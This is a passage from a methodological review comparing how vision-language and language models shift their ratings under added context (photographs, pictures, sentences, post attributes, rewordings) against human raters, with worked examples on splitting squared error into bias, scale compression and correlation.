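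All five models had a positive and statistically significant excess shift. Pixtral's was more than three times the human shift. Overall error (RMSE) also rose by at least 0.2 points for every model, but hardly changed for people.

InternVL3 shows why testing in one context is not enough. Beside a white image, its RMSE was 1.20, almost the same as the new human raters' 1.15, so a researcher who tested only this context might have accepted it as a substitute for them. Beside photographs, its RMSE was 1.43, compared with 1.20 for people.

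### Photographs that do not fit the word

A search engine can easily find a photograph for "piano" but not for a low-imagery word such as "tendency". If the photographs for such words are misleading, poor retrieval might explain the models' errors. Jiang and colleagues had three annotators label one photograph for each of the 500 words as either a clear match, weakly related, or unrelated/misleading. By majority vote, 27% of the photographs for low-imagery words were unrelated or misleading, compared with 4% for the other words.

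The mean rating then shifted as follows between the white image and the photographs:

| | People | Gemma 3 | InternVL3 | LLaVA 1.5 | Pixtral | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated (75 words) | +0.05 | +0.83 | +0.30 | +0.43 | +1.65 | +0.44 |
| Weakly related (189) | +0.38 | +1.22 | +0.61 | +0.53 | +1.65 | +0.87 |
| Clear match (236) | +0.51 | +1.19 | +0.90 | +0.52 | +1.91 | +1.33 |

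People's ratings changed more when the photograph fitted the word better. When the photograph was unrelated, people's ratings barely changed, but Pixtral's rose by 1.65 points. This is the clearest evidence of error in the study, because an unrelated photograph gives no reason to change the rating. When the photograph clearly matched the word, whether the shift looked like an error depended more on the model. LLaVA 1.5's ratings shifted by the same amount as people's, while Pixtral's shifted by 1.4 points more.

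The labels are rough. The three annotators, who also co-wrote the paper, agreed only moderately (Fleiss' κ = 0.40, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and all three chose the same label for fewer than half of the photographs. They labelled only one of the five photographs used for each word, so some words in the "unrelated" group probably had a fitting picture among the other four. But these mistakes mix the groups in the same way for people and models, so they can hardly explain why people's ratings shifted by 0.05 points and Pixtral's by 1.65.

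The small number of unrelated photographs matters more for the other models. The human shift is based on 375 ratings per context, five for each of 75 words. If individual ratings of a word have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which is a guess, the standard error of that shift is 1.5 × √(2/375), or about 0.11 points. Pixtral and Gemma 3 differ from the human shift by far more than this. The excesses of LLaVA 1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, at just under 0.4, are less certain, and InternVL3's excess of 0.25 was not statistically significant.

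### Noise and the error score

Five ratings per word give a noisy average, and this could make people look more stable than they are when the comparison uses RMSE. The squared RMSE is the sum of two parts:

RMSE² = (mean signed error)² + (variance of the errors)

Because RMSE is the square root of this sum, the same added bias raises it less for a noisier rater. Suppose two unbiased raters both begin to rate one point too high. RMSE rises from 0.5 to 1.12 for the rater whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, but only from 2 to 2.24 for the rater whose errors have a standard deviation of 2. Noise in the human averages could therefore hide part of the human loss of accuracy.

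The published figures limit how much of a rise in people's errors rater noise could hide. People's errors beside photographs had a variance of about 1.03. For 1.0 of this to be noise from having only five raters, individual ratings would need a standard deviation above two points, which is a lot on a seven-point scale. Even then, people's RMSE without the noise would have risen by only about 0.1 overall and 0.3 for low-imagery words. The models' RMSE rose by at least 0.23 overall and 0.44 for low-imagery words, so noise cannot explain the difference.

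The starting bias is a more serious problem for LLaVA 1.5, which already overestimated by 1.26 points beside the white image. Extra bias raises RMSE faster when the bias is already large, so even if the model's ratings had shifted by exactly the human 0.39 points, its RMSE would have risen by about 0.25, compared with less than 0.05 for people. Most of its excess in RMSE therefore comes from its starting bias rather than greater sensitivity to photographs. For Pixtral, the same calculation gives the opposite answer, because a human-sized shift would have lowered its RMSE from 1.36 to about 1.19.

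The shift in the mean rating avoids both problems, because noise makes it less precise without biasing it, and the starting offset cancels out. On this measure, LLaVA 1.5 is close to people overall, while the other four models still shift clearly more than people do.

### The white image as a baseline

All of these excess shifts compare a photograph with a white image, because people rated words in only those two contexts. The models also rated the words without any image, and for some models leaving out the image changes the result considerably.

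Pixtral overestimated imagery by 1.55 points with no image and by 1.65 with a matched photograph. The overestimate fell to about 0.4 with noise or a mismatched photograph, and with a white image Pixtral underestimated imagery by 0.10. Its RMSE on low-imagery words followed the same pattern, at 2.68 without an image, 2.67 with a photograph and 1.25 with a white image. The largest effect in the human comparison could therefore be described equally well as Pixtral's reaction to the white image. For a researcher who normally sends words without images, adding a photograph would hardly change Pixtral's accuracy, which was already poor.

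With a matched photograph instead of no image, ratings rose by 0.42 points for InternVL3, 0.94 for Qwen2.5-VL, 1.05 for Gemma 3 and 1.12 for LLaVA 1.5. If a white rectangle has no effect on people's ratings, their shift from no image would also be about 0.4 points. InternVL3's shift would then roughly match theirs, and LLaVA 1.5's would exceed it the most. It seems reasonable to assume that the rectangle has no effect, but nobody has tested this.

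Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL raise their imagery ratings beside a photograph by clearly more than people do. This is the strongest finding because it does not depend on the baseline. Pixtral's ratings also depend far more than people's on which irrelevant picture is present, although it would be wrong to say that photographs in particular make them less accurate. The evidence of error in InternVL3 and LLaVA 1.5 is weaker, because each has a small excess over people's shift on one of the two baselines.

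Other differences between the human and model arms could have contributed. People read a definition of imagery and saw a description for every point on the scale, while the models got one of five short questions. The instructions also told people that the display could be blank or show a picture from an image dataset, which may have led them to give it less weight. Jiang and colleagues found that warning the models about irrelevant images reduced some of their errors, so part of the excess may come from the instructions. People also saw both kinds of display in one session and could notice that the pictures varied, whereas the models could not compare displays.

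The human figure is also an average, and some participants may have shifted by much more than 0.39 points. The result shows that the models differ from the typical rater, but it doesn't rule out that some people would shift as the models did.

Finally, the human arm covers ratings of imagery but not of concreteness, and photographs affected the two differently. An ImageNet photograph lowered the overall RMSE for concreteness in four of the five models, compared with no image. A researcher therefore shouldn't assume that the excess shifts found for imagery apply to another question, let alone to street scenes or video.

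### Tests on newer models

The five models date from 2023 to 2025 and are far smaller than the leading models of late 2026, and nobody appears to have repeated the comparison on the newer models. In the closest experiment, Chen compared 14 VLMs, including Gemini-3.8-Flash, Claude-Opus-5.5 and GPT-6-Sol, with four people at naming objects in photographs at eight levels of blur. At one level, people named 59% of the objects correctly and Gemini 61%. Seven of the 14 models lost as much accuracy as people did. But blurring a photograph changes the item itself, so this result does not show how the models respond to incidental context.

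Chen's method is still useful for such a test. It divides the model's shift by the human shift, R = Δ/Δ_H, so that 1 means the model changes as much as people and 0 means it does not change. The model counts as equivalent to people only if the 90% confidence interval for R lies entirely between 0.80 and 1.25. This is stricter than checking for a significant difference, because a small or noisy study can easily miss a real one. However, the ratio is unstable when people hardly shift. For Pixtral and the unrelated photographs, it would be 1.65/0.05 = 33, but it would fall to 16.5 if the human shift were 0.10. The difference between the model's shift and the human shift would fall only from 1.60 to 1.55 points.

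Several other 2026 studies measured the models' shift but not people's. Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What the Image Shows*, asked 13 VLMs whether a phrase such as "kicked the bucket" was figurative or literal in a given sentence, and told them to ignore the image. Adding an image changed about 20% of the labels on average and about 10% for GPT-5.2. As a control, they kept the image but deleted the instruction to ignore it, which changed 11.6% of the labels on average and 7.7% for GPT-5.2. Under their guidelines, every change caused by the image is an error, but it is unknown whether people would make fewer such errors.

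Six people labeled the sentences, but each person saw any given sentence with only one kind of image. This design can estimate an average shift in ratings, as in the study of words, but counting changed labels requires the same person to label the same sentence twice. Researchers would also need to know how often people change a label when nothing else has changed. Omar and colleagues compared how well annotators agreed when they saw fitting images and when they saw misleading ones. In one group of three people, κ was 0.65 in both cases, and in the other it fell from 0.62 to 0.52. With 50 sentences per condition, the study could detect only differences of about 0.20 or more, so they rightly call the human result unresolved.

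*Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose* (2026) found that an added question about what another person can see changed the choices of six GPT models and Qwen3.8-27B, but it also did not ask people the same question. *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (2026) found that two current VLMs reported many illusions in the direction known from human perception, but it took that direction from earlier literature. For some figures, the models gave the same answers to control images that do not fool people, so they may have recognised the type of figure and given the textbook answer.

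Even when human data exist, comparing standardized effect sizes can mislead. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026), models answered as participants in 15 experiments whose human results were known. The paper compared effects using Cohen's d, the difference between two conditions divided by the standard deviation of the answers. The estimates for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a smaller open model, missed the human values by 0.80 on average, while those for three frontier models missed by 1.25 to 3.90. These figures do not show that frontier models shift further than people in scale points, because the frontier models' answers also varied too little, and in one experiment they did not vary at all within a condition. Dividing an ordinary shift by a tiny standard deviation gives a huge d. The same caution applies to the larger-than-human effects in earlier replications that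 *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) describes.

A model with an excess shift of zero may still not react as people do, because it could shift on different items. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) compared 22 language models with 132 people on text-only moral dilemmas. People became most willing to break a rule when the person in need was family rather than a stranger, whereas most models responded most to a statement of the consequences. GPT-4o-Mini agreed with people on 65% of the original dilemmas, and OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B on only 35%. Yet for two of the three kinds of change, OpenHermes matched people better on which dilemmas shifted most, with rank correlations of 0.52 and 0.61 against 0.40 and 0.50 for GPT-4o-Mini. The human survey had only 20 dilemmas, so these differences between models are well within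 chance. The survey better supports the simpler point that a model can agree with people in one context without agreeing about what should change in another.

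## What if the context ought to change the answer?

Zero shift is the right standard only when the context is irrelevant to the question. If the question is how strongly the word "knife" suggests harm in a particular sentence, "he cut himself with a knife" deserves a higher rating than "he chopped vegetables with a knife", and a model that rates them the same is wrong even though its ratings are stable.

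If human ratings are the standard, a model can fail by over-reacting to context (its ratings shift more than people's), under-reacting (they shift less), or shifting its ratings in the wrong direction. A test that measures only stability misses under-reaction and penalizes a model whose ratings shift as people's do.

### A picture before a sentence

In *Predicting Sentence Acceptability Judgments in Multimodal Contexts*, Jang, Ilinykh and colleagues (2026) tested a context that people can easily ignore. The task was to rate how natural a sentence sounds, from 1 (very unnatural) to 4 (very natural). They took 75 sentences from news, books and Wikipedia, and made three damaged versions of each by translating it into Czech, French or German and back with an old translation system. One damaged news sentence began "But the reply does not seem".

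GPT-5 drew a picture for each original sentence. Participants saw either no picture, the picture for that sentence or the picture for a different one. Those who saw a picture first had to pick out its most prominent object, so they can hardly have overlooked it. Each participant rated 20 sentences in only one of the three conditions, and Jang and colleagues recruited 20 to 25 people for each set of sentences in each condition. The mean human ratings were:

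| | No picture | Relevant picture | Irrelevant picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sentences (75) | 3.54 | 3.54 | 3.53 |
| Damaged sentences (225) | 1.96 | 2.02 | 1.94 |

The largest shift in human ratings is 0.06 points, for damaged sentences after a relevant picture, perhaps because the picture makes the intended meaning slightly easier to understand. The human standard is close to zero, so any sizeable shift in a model's ratings is an over-reaction.

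Jang and colleagues gave the same task to seven models released by early 2025. When a picture came first, the ratings from GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B were compressed, with low ratings rising and high ones falling. InternVL3-8B's ratings changed in the opposite way, which Jang and colleagues cannot explain. They show the size of these effects only in graphs.

Compression is easy to miss. If a picture turns every rating x into 0.5 + 0.8x, a sentence rated 1.5 moves to 1.7 and one rated 3.5 moves to 3.3, so their average shift is zero. Spearman's correlation doesn't change either, because the sentences stay in the same order. The compression shows up as a slope of 0.8 in a regression of the ratings with a picture on the ratings without one. Noise in the ratings without a picture would also flatten an ordinary regression line, so Jang and colleagues used total least squares, which allows for noise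 in both sets of ratings.

The pictures also affected how well the models' ratings followed the human ones. The table gives Spearman's correlations for four of the seven models:

| | No picture | Relevant picture | Irrelevant picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| InternVL3-1B | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.16 |

GPT-4o's ratings were compressed but correlated with human ratings almost as well as before, while InternVL3-1B's ratings became nearly useless. Jang and colleagues also scored the open models without asking for a rating, using the average log probability they gave each sentence's words. On this measure, InternVL3-1B's correlation with human ratings fell only from 0.72 to 0.70. The picture therefore disturbed this model's written ratings much more than the probabilities it gave the sentences.

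It is less clear that the pictures themselves caused the compression. In the conditions with a picture, the models also had to pick out the most prominent object, and both the question and their reply stayed in the input when they rated the sentence. This added text, which is known to compress people's ratings. *How Furiously Can Colourless Green Ideas Sleep?* (Lau, Armendariz and colleagues, 2020) found this effect when people read three sentences before the one they rated, even if those three came from another document. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) suggests that people can filter out a picture more easily than a text, whereas models keep both as part of one context. A condition with the question and reply but no picture would have tested whether the added text alone compressed the models' ratings.

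Comparing relevant with irrelevant pictures avoids the problem, because both conditions include the extra text. For the three larger models in the table, the correlations in these two conditions differ by at most 0.01. Adding material seems to have reduced their accuracy by about the same amount whether or not the picture fitted the sentence.

### Sentences that change the meaning of a word

In *SCRIBE*, Kolling, Moussa and colleagues (2026) studied context that should change the answer. They asked 921 people to rate, from 0 to 6, how strongly a property applies to a word, using 323 word-property pairs. Participants saw the word alone or in a sentence written to weaken or strengthen its link with the property. Four open language models rated the same pairs from text alone, and Kolling and colleagues averaged the models' ratings.

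| | Weakening sentence | Word alone | Strengthening sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.67 | 3.23 | 4.23 |
| Models | 1.58 | 2.18 | 3.54 |

The models' ratings moved in the right direction but slightly too far. From the weakening to the strengthening sentences, people's ratings rose by 1.56 points and the models' by 1.96, an excess of 0.40 points. Most of this excess comes from the strengthening sentences, which raised ratings above those for the word alone by 1.00 point in people and 1.36 in the models. The models also rated about one point too low throughout, which does not affect the shifts.

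Llama-3.1-8B wrote the sentences and was also one of the four models that rated them. Its sentences may contain cues that language models pick up more readily than people do, so the over-reaction could be smaller for text written by people.

### Posts whose attributes vary at random

Some judgments depend on several parts of the context at once. Whether a post is hateful, for example, can depend on its words, who wrote it and what came before it. A slur that members of a group use among themselves may be an insult when an outsider uses it. Testing one change at a time would require a separate experiment for each change.

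A conjoint experiment varies all of them together. Researchers write a template for a post and list the possible values of each attribute, such as the slur or the author's group. A computer then draws the value of every attribute at random for each post. Because the draws are independent, posts with a slur do not differ systematically from posts without one in any other respect. The effect of the slur is then a simple difference:

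Effect of an attribute = (share of posts flagged with the attribute) − (share flagged without it)

This is called the average marginal component effect because it averages over all the other attributes. Researchers calculate it separately for people and for a model, then subtract the human effect from the model's, as they would with context shifts. For example, if a slur raised the share of posts that people flag by 40 percentage points and the share that a model flags by 50, the model would be over-reacting by 10 points.

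Davidson (2025), in *Multimodal large language models can make context-sensitive hate speech evaluations*, used conjoint experiments to compare multimodal models with 1,854 people. The models received a hate speech policy and simulated social media posts that varied in their use of slurs, the user's demographics and other attributes. Larger and more advanced models made context-sensitive judgments that were closely aligned with people's. But biases related to demographics and particular words were still pervasive, especially in smaller models, and some models reacted strongly to visual cues about a user's identity. Prompting could make the models more sensitive to context but could not eliminate that sensitivity, so researchers can't rely on an instruction to make a model ignore who wrote a post.

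Separating legitimate sensitivity from bias requires looking at combinations of attributes. In the next invented example, the author is either a member of the group that the slur refers to or an outsider:

| Share of posts flagged | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| No slur, member | 10% | 0% |
| No slur, outsider | 10% | 20% |
| Slur, member | 30% | 40% |
| Slur, outsider | 70% | 60% |

The model and people show the same average effects: a slur raises the share by 40 points, and having an outsider as the author raises it by 20. But people treat the author as relevant only when the post contains a slur, while the model flags one in five harmless posts by outsiders and none by members. To find this bias, researchers have to calculate the effect of the author separately for posts with and without a slur.

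The effect of context on human ratings is also a weaker standard for hate speech than for an impression such as how safe a street looks. When a written policy defines what counts as hateful, people can misapply it, and their prejudices may influence which authors they flag. If the author's identity is irrelevant under the policy, a model is right to ignore it even if human raters don't. Researchers should therefore decide which attributes ought to matter before they look at the human results.

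*AI reasoning effort mirrors human decision time on content moderation tasks* (Davidson, 2025) reports a related conjoint experiment that measured both effort and choices on pairs of posts. People took longer on the decisions for which three frontier models used more reasoning, and both people and models put in more effort when the two posts were alike on important attributes. This suggests that people and models find the same kinds of comparisons difficult, although they could still choose different posts.

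The Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech* describes a much larger test of text-only moderation, with 1.3 million sentences covering every combination of the attributes. Some systems flagged slurs even when the rest of the sentence was positive. These systems seem to react too little to context, but the test had no human ratings to show how often people would have flagged the same sentences.

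### Rewordings that change the meaning

*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* provides the clearest case of under-reaction. It paired each of 30 short moral scenarios with a second version that had nearly the same words but a different meaning. This changes the item rather than its context, but the comparison with people works the same way. In the United States, 374 people rated either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). The model labelled GPT-4 in the study was GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model.

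| Change in the scenario | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigning to release wrongfully → rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Taking a shortcut → running on the course to win a marathon | −2.51 → 1.22 | −3.80 → −3.90 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats → rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
| Missing the start of a concert → one's own wedding to help a colleague start a car | 2.90 → 1.20 | 2.96 → 3.84 |

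GPT-4o-mini rated running a marathon on the course as almost the worst thing a person can do. In the wedding scenario, its rating moved in the opposite direction from human ratings, though the greater sacrifice arguably makes the favour more generous.

GPT-4o-mini would have passed a test of stability alone. Its ratings changed by only 0.42 points on average between the original and reworded scenarios, while people's changed by 2.20, and its ratings of the two versions correlated at 0.99. It would also have passed an ordinary validation on the original scenarios, where its ratings correlated with people's at 0.99, but on the reworded scenarios that correlation was only 0.53.

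The other three models reacted more, but still less than people. The average movement was 0.75 points for GPT-3.5, 1.18 for Llama-3.1-70B and 1.25 for Centaur, a version of Llama trained on people's answers in psychology experiments. All four are far behind the models of late 2026, so these figures do not show how much a current model would under-react.

A small shift may also be the correct response. In *Visual Affect Analysis*, Nowicki, Marciniak and colleagues (2026) asked two VLMs to predict how strongly a picture would evoke an emotion in a particular person. Adding the person's age, gender, country and emotional state had only small and inconsistent effects. That would be correct if people with different backgrounds responded alike to these pictures, but a fault if their responses differed greatly.

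A human-like shift in ratings does not necessarily carry over to a model's other outputs. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, told eight text models to answer as people from particular demographic groups. The models' answers to personality and values questionnaires shifted in ways consistent with real human patterns, but the probabilities they gave to different replies to everyday requests showed no such shifts.

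### Comparing two sets of shifts

Let dᵢ be the model's shift on item i and gᵢ the human shift on the same item. There are three common ways to compare them:

- **Size.** The excess shift compares the average shifts. If items move in opposite directions, they cancel, so researchers may compare the average sizes (1/n) Σ |dᵢ| and (1/n) Σ |gᵢ| instead.
- **Direction.** This is the share of items on which dᵢ and gᵢ have the same sign.
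- **Pattern.** The correlation between dᵢ and gᵢ shows whether the model shifts most on the items where people do. The cosine, Σ dᵢgᵢ / √(Σ dᵢ² · Σ gᵢ²), is similar but does not subtract the averages first. If every item rises by about one point in both people and the model, the cosine is close to 1, while the correlation depends only on the small differences between items. Neither detects a model whose shifts are all ten times too large.

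The average distance between the shifts, (1/n) Σ |dᵢ − gᵢ|, is a useful addition because it is zero only if the model's shift matches the human shift on every item.

Suppose that people and three models rate how safe it would be to walk along four streets. They rate each street first from a photograph alone, then with a sentence of local information added, such as "This street is closed to cars" or "Lorries use this street."

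| | People | Model C | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street 1 | +2.0 | −0.5 | +1.0 | 0 |
| Street 2 | +1.0 | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Street 3 | −0.5 | +1.0 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Street 4 | −0.5 | +2.0 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Average shift | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.25 | 0 |
| Average size of shift | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Same direction as people | | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Correlation with people's shifts | | −0.89 | 1 | undefined |
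| Cosine | | −0.55 | 1 | undefined |
| Average distance from people's shifts | | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Model C's shifts are as large as people's on average, and its excess shift is zero, but it is wrong about every street. Even Model E, whose ratings don't change with the added information, is closer to people's responses. Model D's shifts are half as large as people's, but they are always in the right direction and correlate perfectly with people's shifts.

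The moral scenarios show that the choice of measure matters with real data too. The study publishes the mean ratings of both versions of each scenario, which is enough to calculate every measure for GPT-4o-mini:

| | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Average shift | +0.02 | +0.29 |
| Average size of shift | 2.20 | 0.42 |
| Same direction as people | | 24 of 30 |
| Correlation with people's shifts | | 0.48 |
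| Cosine | | 0.44 |
| Average distance from people's shifts | | 1.93 |

GPT-4o-mini's ratings changed far too little with the new wording, but the average shift makes the model look over-sensitive. People's average shift is close to zero because they generally rated bad actions as less bad and good actions as less good under the new wording, and these changes cancelled out.

Agreement in direction overstates how closely the model matches people. The prisoner scenario counts as agreement because both ratings fell, although people's fell by 3.95 points and the model's by 0.05. Most of the model's original ratings were also close to −4 or +4, so they had little room to move except toward the middle of the scale, the same direction people's ratings moved.

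The same tendency inflates the correlation of 0.48. Among the 14 scenarios that people originally rated as unethical, the correlation between the shifts is −0.02, and among the 16 they rated as ethical it is 0.12. Within each group, GPT-4o-mini's shifts are therefore almost no help in predicting which rewordings changed people's ratings most. The average distance supports the same conclusion, since it is 1.93 points for GPT-4o-mini and would be 2.20 for a model that never changed its ratings.

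Comparing shifts item by item requires many raters, because each shift is the difference between two averages and contains the noise of both. With about 187 people per version, the noise in the human shift for one moral scenario has a standard deviation of only about 0.2 points. The word study by Jiang and colleagues has only five ratings per word. If individual ratings there have a standard deviation of 1.5, the noise would be about 0.95 points, more than twice the average human shift. With that much noise, even a model that matched people perfectly would correlate only weakly with their measured shifts.

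## Why can a model order items well and still score them wrongly?

Spearman's correlation is unaffected by a constant offset or an evenly compressed scale, so it can be perfect even if nearly every rating is wrong. Splitting the squared error into parts shows which kind of mistake a model makes.

### Three parts of the squared error

The mean squared error (MSE) is the square of RMSE, so it splits into squared bias and the variance of the errors, as in the comparison with human raters. To see why, let b be the mean signed error, or average bias. Each error is then eᵢ = b + uᵢ, where uᵢ is the part that differs from item to item. Squaring and averaging gives:

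MSE = (1/n) Σ (b + uᵢ)² = b² + (2b/n) Σ uᵢ + (1/n) Σ uᵢ²

The uᵢ add up to zero, so the middle term disappears. The last term is the variance of the errors:

MSE = b² + variance of the errors

A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare derives the same split for statistical estimators. The variance can be split again. Let sₘ be the standard deviation of the readings, sₕ that of the reference ratings, and r Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely the pairs follow a straight line. By the usual formula for the variance of a difference:

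variance of the errors = sₘ² + sₕ² − 2r sₘsₕ = (sₘ − sₕ)² + 2sₘsₕ(1 − r)

The first term, (sₘ − sₕ)², comes from the model stretching or compressing the scale, and is zero when its readings spread as widely as the human ratings. The second, 2sₘsₕ(1 − r), comes from imperfect correlation. *Mean squared error, deconstructed* (2021) also applied several splits of this general kind to predictions of river flow at 1,021 gauges.

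Suppose that people rate the safety of four streets at 2, 4, 6 and 8 on a scale from 0 to 10, and that three models make one kind of mistake each:

| | Model F | Model G | Model H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings | 4, 6, 8, 10 | 3.5, 4.5, 5.5, 6.5 | 4, 2, 8, 6 |
| Squared average bias | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Scale use | 0 | 1.25 | 0 |
| Imperfect correlation | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| MSE | 4 | 1.25 | 4 |
| Spearman's ρ | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |

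Spearman's correlation is 1 for both Models F and G, but it measures even the correlation part only roughly, because if a model bunches its high ratings together and keeps them in order, Pearson's correlation falls while Spearman's stays at 1.

The correlation part also has a weakness, because it shrinks when a model uses less of the scale. If a program gives every street a 5, its correlation part is zero and its whole MSE, which is also 5, counts as compression, even though the program can't tell the streets apart.

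Models F and H have the same MSE, but subtracting a constant corrects only F's readings. Model G's readings also become exact if the researcher doubles their distance from 5. No such formula can put Model H's streets in the right order.

### Better order and a larger error

Qwen2.5-VL's imagery ratings in the word study by Jiang and colleagues moved in both directions at once. When a retrieved ImageNet photograph replaced the white image, RMSE rose from 1.440 to 1.782, so the ratings were further from people's. But Spearman's correlation rose from 0.195 to 0.576, so their order was much better. The mean signed error, which went from +0.33 to +1.33, explains the conflict:

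- White image: 1.440² = 2.07, of which 0.33² = 0.11 is squared bias and 1.96 is the variance of the errors.
- Photograph: 1.782² = 3.18, of which 1.33² = 1.77 is squared bias and 1.41 is the variance of the errors.

The photographs increased the squared bias by 1.66 and reduced the remaining variance by 0.55. Subtracting the average bias in each context would give an RMSE of 1.40 beside the white image and 1.19 beside the photographs. For comparison, a program that always answered with the human average of 4.21 would have an RMSE of 1.44. Qwen2.5-VL's ratings beside the white image were no more accurate than this program's.

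The same calculation gives a similar result for the other four models:

| | Squared bias, white → photo | Remaining variance, white → photo | Spearman's ρ, white → photo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.23 → 2.53 | 1.79 → 1.66 | 0.414 → 0.413 |
| InternVL3 | 0.04 → 0.83 | 1.48 → 1.32 | 0.561 → 0.624 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 1.59 → 3.13 | 2.18 → 2.01 | −0.007 → 0.183 |
| Pixtral | 0.01 → 2.72 | 1.96 → 1.44 | 0.365 → 0.578 |
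| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.11 → 1.77 | 1.96 → 1.41 | 0.195 → 0.576 |

In every model, all of the increase in error comes from the average bias, and the remaining variance falls. People showed the same pattern on a smaller scale when they rated 500 of these words. Their squared bias rose from 0.06 to 0.41, their remaining variance fell from 1.26 to 1.03, and their Spearman correlation with the published ratings rose from 0.67 to 0.75.

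The better ordering and the larger bias probably have the same cause. The photograph clearly matched 72% of high-imagery words but only 21% of low-imagery words. Qwen2.5-VL's ratings rose most when the photograph matched the word, so the photographs raised its ratings by an average of 1.29 points for high-imagery words and 0.69 for low-imagery words. The overall rise would increase the bias, and the wider gap between the two groups would improve the ordering.

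With photographs retrieved for other words, Qwen2.5-VL's correlation was −0.163, so the improvement depends on photographs that match the word. The model may be using a shortcut by partly rating how well the picture fits the word.

Jiang and colleagues do not report Pearson's correlation or the spread of the readings, so dividing the remaining variance of 1.41 between compression and imperfect correlation requires an assumption. If Pearson's correlation is also 0.576, the readings must have a standard deviation between about 0.7 and 1.0, compared with 1.44 for the human ratings. Compression would then account for roughly 0.2 to 0.6 of the 1.41, and imperfect correlation for the rest.

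Which model looks best can also depend on whether models are judged on shape or level. Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, measured how faint a pattern can be before a model stops reporting it. They showed eight open models filtered noise, from coarse to fine, and asked in 25 wordings whether the image contained a pattern. Sensitivity is 1 divided by the contrast at which the model says "yes" half the time. People are most sensitive to patterns of medium fineness, so the human curve peaks in the middle.

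Qwen2.5-VL-3B matched the shape of the human curve best, with a Pearson correlation of 0.86, but its RMSE of 131.6 tied for the worst. LLaVA-1.5-7B had the lowest RMSE, 109.8, but a correlation of only 0.54. Qwen would be the better choice for a researcher who wants to know which patterns are hardest for a model, and LLaVA for one who needs the actual thresholds. But LLaVA's error was only 17% smaller than the worst, so it still matches human thresholds poorly.

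### Ratings that are too high overall

Newer models can also order items well but score them with a large offset. In *Beauty is in the AI of the beholder*, Grandas, Cely-Acosta and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.20 to rate 102 photographs of faces. The scale ran from 1 ("much less attractive than average") to 7 ("much more attractive than average"), and 2,513 people had already rated the same faces on it.

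| | Mean rating | Spearman's ρ with individual raters |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.02 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5.3 | 4.41 | 0.43–0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.53 | 0.43–0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.69 | 0.43–0.46 |
| Grok 4.20 | 5.21 | 0.33 |

The human figure of 0.35 is low because it compares individuals, whose tastes differ. The correlation with the average human rating of each face was 0.74 to 0.76 for three of the models, 0.58 for Grok and 0.59 for a typical person. But the models did worse than people on absolute agreement with individual raters, with intraclass correlations between 0.08 and 0.19, compared with 0.27 between people.

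Comparing how models and people order the faces slightly favours the models, because each model rating is an average over several runs, while each person rated a face once. Grandas and colleagues averaged six runs for GPT and Claude, nine for Gemini and 41 for Grok, to bring the reliability of each average to at least 0.95. The reliability of a single run was 0.79 for GPT and Claude, 0.70 for Gemini and 0.32 for Grok. Correlation is roughly proportional to the square root of reliability, so with a single run, Grok's correlation with an individual person would fall from 0.33 to about 0.33 × √(0.32/0.95) = 0.19. The other three models would still reach about 0.37 to 0.42.

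The offset of 1.4 to 2.2 points doesn't necessarily mean that the models misjudge the faces. The ratings are relative to an "average" face, and people and models may use different averages. People rated the typical face in this set about one point below the middle of the scale, so their "average" was not the average of these photographs. The exact question people saw is also unknown, and Grandas and colleagues took their wording from another study by the same laboratory. But a study that used a model in place of these raters would still report the wrong level.

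Subtracting the offset would still leave some errors. After allowing for age and ethnicity, people rated male faces 0.65 points lower than female ones, while the gap in the models' ratings was only about 0.1 to 0.2 points. A researcher who used the models to measure this gap would find less than a third of it, and could not detect the shortfall from the good rank correlations. Compression may explain part of the shortfall, since the models used a narrower range of scores than people did, which shrinks every difference between groups.

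Qoves, a company that sells personalised beauty advice, ran and funded the study and employs all five authors. It has a commercial interest in how far people trust general chatbots to judge their looks. However, the human ratings come from a public dataset, and the researchers registered their main analysis in advance. They added Spearman's correlation later.

### Scores that avoid the ends of the scale

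Compression matters more when each score has a fixed meaning. In the clock-drawing test, which doctors use to screen for cognitive impairment, a patient draws a clock showing a given time, and a clinician scores the drawing from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) gave four models 597 drawings, about 100 at each score level.

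GPT-5 did best, with a mean absolute error of 0.67. It was within one point of the reference score for 92% of the drawings, about the same as the best image model Zhang and colleagues trained on scored clock drawings (91%). But GPT-5 gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings with a reference score of 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 with a reference score of 5. Most of these errors are one point, so they hardly affect the 92%.

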